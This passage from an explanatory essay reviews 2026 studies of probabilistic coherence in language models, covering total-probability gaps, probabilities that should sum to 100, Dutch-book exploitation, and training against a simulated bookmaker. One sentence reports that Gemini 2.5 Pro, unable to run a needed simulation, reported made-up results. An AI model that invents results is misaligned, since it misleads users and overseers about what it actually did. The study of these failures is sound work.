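The blogger RobertM (2026) made a similar point in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever made a mistake. RobertM also thought that in most of the experiments larger models were as incoherent as smaller ones or less so. In the comments on the post, one of Hägele's co-authors agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. Another reply from the team defended the paper, arguing that measured trends predict the behaviour of future systems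 better than thought experiments do. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" and describe the effect of long tasks as their most robust finding.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors but doubts that this reveals anything about the models. On many questions, there are short plausible arguments for only one or two of the possible answers, but long plausible arguments for several. Answers from longer runs would then be more scattered, whoever was answering. Comparing runs on the same question does not rule this out, since the same explanation could apply to each question separately.

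### Two routes to one probability

Other tests look for incoherence in the sense that the Dutch book and accuracy arguments use. One of them relies on the law of total probability, which says that the probability of a claim X is the average of its probabilities in each possible case z, weighted by how likely the case is:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a news source is careful. It gives the source's latest claim a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. These answers imply that the claim has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If the model gives the claim a probability of 0.80 when asked directly, its answers are incoherent.

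Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven recent models questions like these, using the same 1,590 prompts for each. Each question had its own conversation, so a model had no access to its other answers. Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the implied one in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which moving from 1% to 2% counts about as much as moving from 33% to 50%. In the example, the gap is 1.39 − 1.05 = 0.34. For probabilities near one half, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

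Some of the gap could come from the wording of a question. Potash therefore asked some questions in three wordings and estimated the persistent gap that would remain if the effects of wording averaged out. The persistent gap gives extra weight to large discrepancies, so it can exceed the mean gap. The questions also had known correct answers, which allowed Potash to measure each model's error:

| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap | Mean error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
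|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

(Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model writes as it reasons.)

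The two most coherent models are off by less than two percentage points on average. More accurate models generally have smaller gaps, as the optimisation argument would lead us to expect. For example, the mean gap of Claude Opus 5.5 is a third of that of Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and faster model from the same company. But DeepSeek V4-Pro is about as accurate as Opus and has one of the largest persistent gaps. It is almost exactly coherent on most questions and consistently wrong on a few. Longer reasoning doesn't predict coherence either. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, and when a model happened to reason longer about one wording of a question than another, its gap was no smaller.

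Mean gaps were much larger on harder problems. When the prompt for an invented problem stated every probability, no model's mean gap was above 0.055. When the prompt described the evidence only in words and the claim had several linked parts, the mean gap was 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Haiku.

Within every model, answers with larger gaps also tended to have larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash points out that this is partly arithmetic. If the direct answer and the implied one differ by 0.5, at least one of them must be 0.25 or more from the truth. Someone who doesn't know the right answers can therefore use the check to find unreliable ones, but not to tell whether the direct or the implied answer is worse. Gemini's direct answer was usually further from the truth than its implied one, while the opposite was true for Haiku and DeepSeek.

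Seven models from six companies are too few to separate the effect of capability from that of training. The models also differed in reasoning effort. Most ran at medium, but DeepSeek and GLM ran at high, and Grok was set to low to save money.

### Probabilities that should add up to 100

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) used a simpler check. They gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as someone taking an exam, and asked for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100%. For 14 models, the total was on average 4 to 17 points too high. For the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was on average 5 and 8 points too low. When a scenario stated the probability, every model reported it correctly.

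Cho and Koshiyama describe a high total as optimism. The total alone cannot show optimism, because a model that gives 60% to success and 50% to failure has the same total as one that gives 50% to success and 60% to failure. They therefore look at the two averages separately. But the total is enough to measure incoherence.

Size had no uniform effect. OpenAI's larger model was closer to 100% than its smaller one, and so was Google's. Mistral's larger model was further away. Anthropic's Sonnet missed by more than either the smaller Haiku or the larger Opus. The Qwen3 models show how much depends on the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. These are their average departures from 100, in percentage points:

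| Parameters | Before chat training | After chat training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| 4 billion | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| 8 billion | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| 14 billion | +16.1 | −0.1 |

The larger models look much more coherent after chat training, and among the finished chatbots coherence improves with size. It does not among the original text predictors, where the two largest models were the furthest from 100. An average error close to zero can also result from large errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

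Cho and Koshiyama tested five of the models, ranging from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, on two further rules. The models rarely gave "A and B" a higher probability than A, making this error on 0% to 10% of the items. They erred much more often on the rule that a claim's probability should never fall as the evidence for it grows stronger, breaking it on 27% to 47% of the items. Chance may explain part of the difference, because a small random change can reverse the order of two steps that deserve nearly the same probability.

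How consistent a model appears also depends on how researchers obtain its probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested one model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 480 pairs consisting of a claim and its negation, whose probabilities should sum to 1. When the model was asked to write down its probabilities, the sum was off by 0.122 on average. When the researchers instead used the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as the next word, the average error was 0.293, more than twice as large, and the model favoured "no" for both the claim and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs.

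Li and colleagues also tested TypeSafe's model Jev, which was trained specifically to give probabilities. Its average miss was only 0.064. Confident answers can make a model look coherent, because probabilities near 0 and 1 leave little room for error in their total, so the team repeated the comparison on pairs where Jev and Qwen gave similar probabilities. Jev was still more coherent than Qwen's next-word probabilities, but not fully coherent. When exactly one of three labels had to be correct, its probabilities for them added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1, and its misses on negation were about five times what random variation between runs would produce.

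### What training rewards

Dragonevskiy measured incoherence as the profit a bookmaker could guarantee. Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters gave nearly coherent answers to questions in a single format. But by combining bets on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats, the bookmaker could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. The largest profits came from the 7-billion-parameter model, on facts where its answers were uncertain.

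A theorem in the same paper gives a reason size alone might not help. Suppose two authors write equal amounts of text. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it, and the first writes 60% of the formal text and 40% of the informal text. A model that predicts text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after an informal one. A bookmaker can then buy a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true from the model for 0.40 in an informal conversation and sell the model an identical ticket for 0.60 in a formal one, making 0.20 whether or not the claim is true. A larger model would not fix this, because 0.6 and 0.4 are the correct predictions of the text.

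Dragonevskiy accepts the reasonable objection that style is evidence about which author is writing, but answers that a user who happens to ask formally has provided no evidence about the claim. The standard training objective doesn't compare a system's answers to the same question asked in two styles, so it doesn't penalise the difference. This is an example of the blind spot that Arbital lists as a loophole. Training can therefore make a system extremely good at what the objective measures and still leave an obvious incoherence in place.

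The theorem applies only to models trained purely to predict text, and further training can target the inconsistency. When Dragonevskiy trained a model against a simulated bookmaker, the profit from bets on negations fell by a factor of about 100. At first, half of the training runs produced models whose answers were coherent but uninformative. Adding a reward for calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match how often claims turn out true, fixed this without reducing the model's accuracy on its tasks. In a later experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model had almost no measurable incoherence, but part of this coherence was overconfidence, because the model was nearly certain of most of its answers.

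A model also can't check its answers against earlier ones if each conversation starts afresh. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities in 30 sets of related forecasting questions. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, a bookmaker could exploit the answers to more than half of the sets in nearly every combination of model and rule. When all the questions in a set were asked in one conversation, the share of exploitable sets fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single set for Gemma 4 31B. The models could apply the rules of probability to answers they could see.

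The same team compared models with an ideal learner that updates its probabilities exactly as the evidence requires. One task was to identify an invented protein from a series of experiments. Without written reasoning, every model's final probability for the right answer was, on average, more than 30 percentage points below the ideal learner's. With it, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal learner. In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula and had to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation but had no way to run one, and it reported made-up results. Given a programming environment, it wrote and ran a suitable program and matched the ideal learner.

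In these results, more computation brought a model's beliefs closer to what probability theory requires, whereas Potash found no benefit from longer reasoning. The two findings are compatible. Filbry and colleagues compared models that could work through a calculation with models that had to answer at once, while Potash compared models that could all do the calculation but differed in how much they wrote. Writing more may not help once a model has done the calculation.

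### From tested models to arbitrarily capable agents

More capable agents are not always more coherent, since the probabilities from Mistral's larger model added up to a total further from 100% than those from its smaller one. Coherence may still tend to improve with capability, and Potash's results give some support for this. But we can't extend that tendency to agents far more capable than any existing model without knowing how they will be trained, because chat training can reverse the apparent effect of size, as it did in the Qwen3 models.

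The tests also cover only rules that a human thought of and could check. Most involve two or three claims at a time, so they would miss larger conflicts like the one about the raffle. Developers can train a model to pass a known test. Success would then show that someone had removed a violation humans could foresee, which is all the optimisation argument predicts. Neither the argument nor the tests can show how many violations remain that humans cannot foresee.

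An agent could improve steadily on every existing test without its beliefs as a whole becoming more coherent, because more capable agents take on harder questions. Suppose one agent is incoherent on 5% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and a tenth of its questions are hard. Its overall rate of incoherence is 8.5%. Its successor is incoherent on 1% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, but nine-tenths of its questions are hard, so its overall rate is 18.1%. A benchmark with fixed questions would show that the successor is better at both kinds of question, but not that its overall rate of incoherence has more than doubled.
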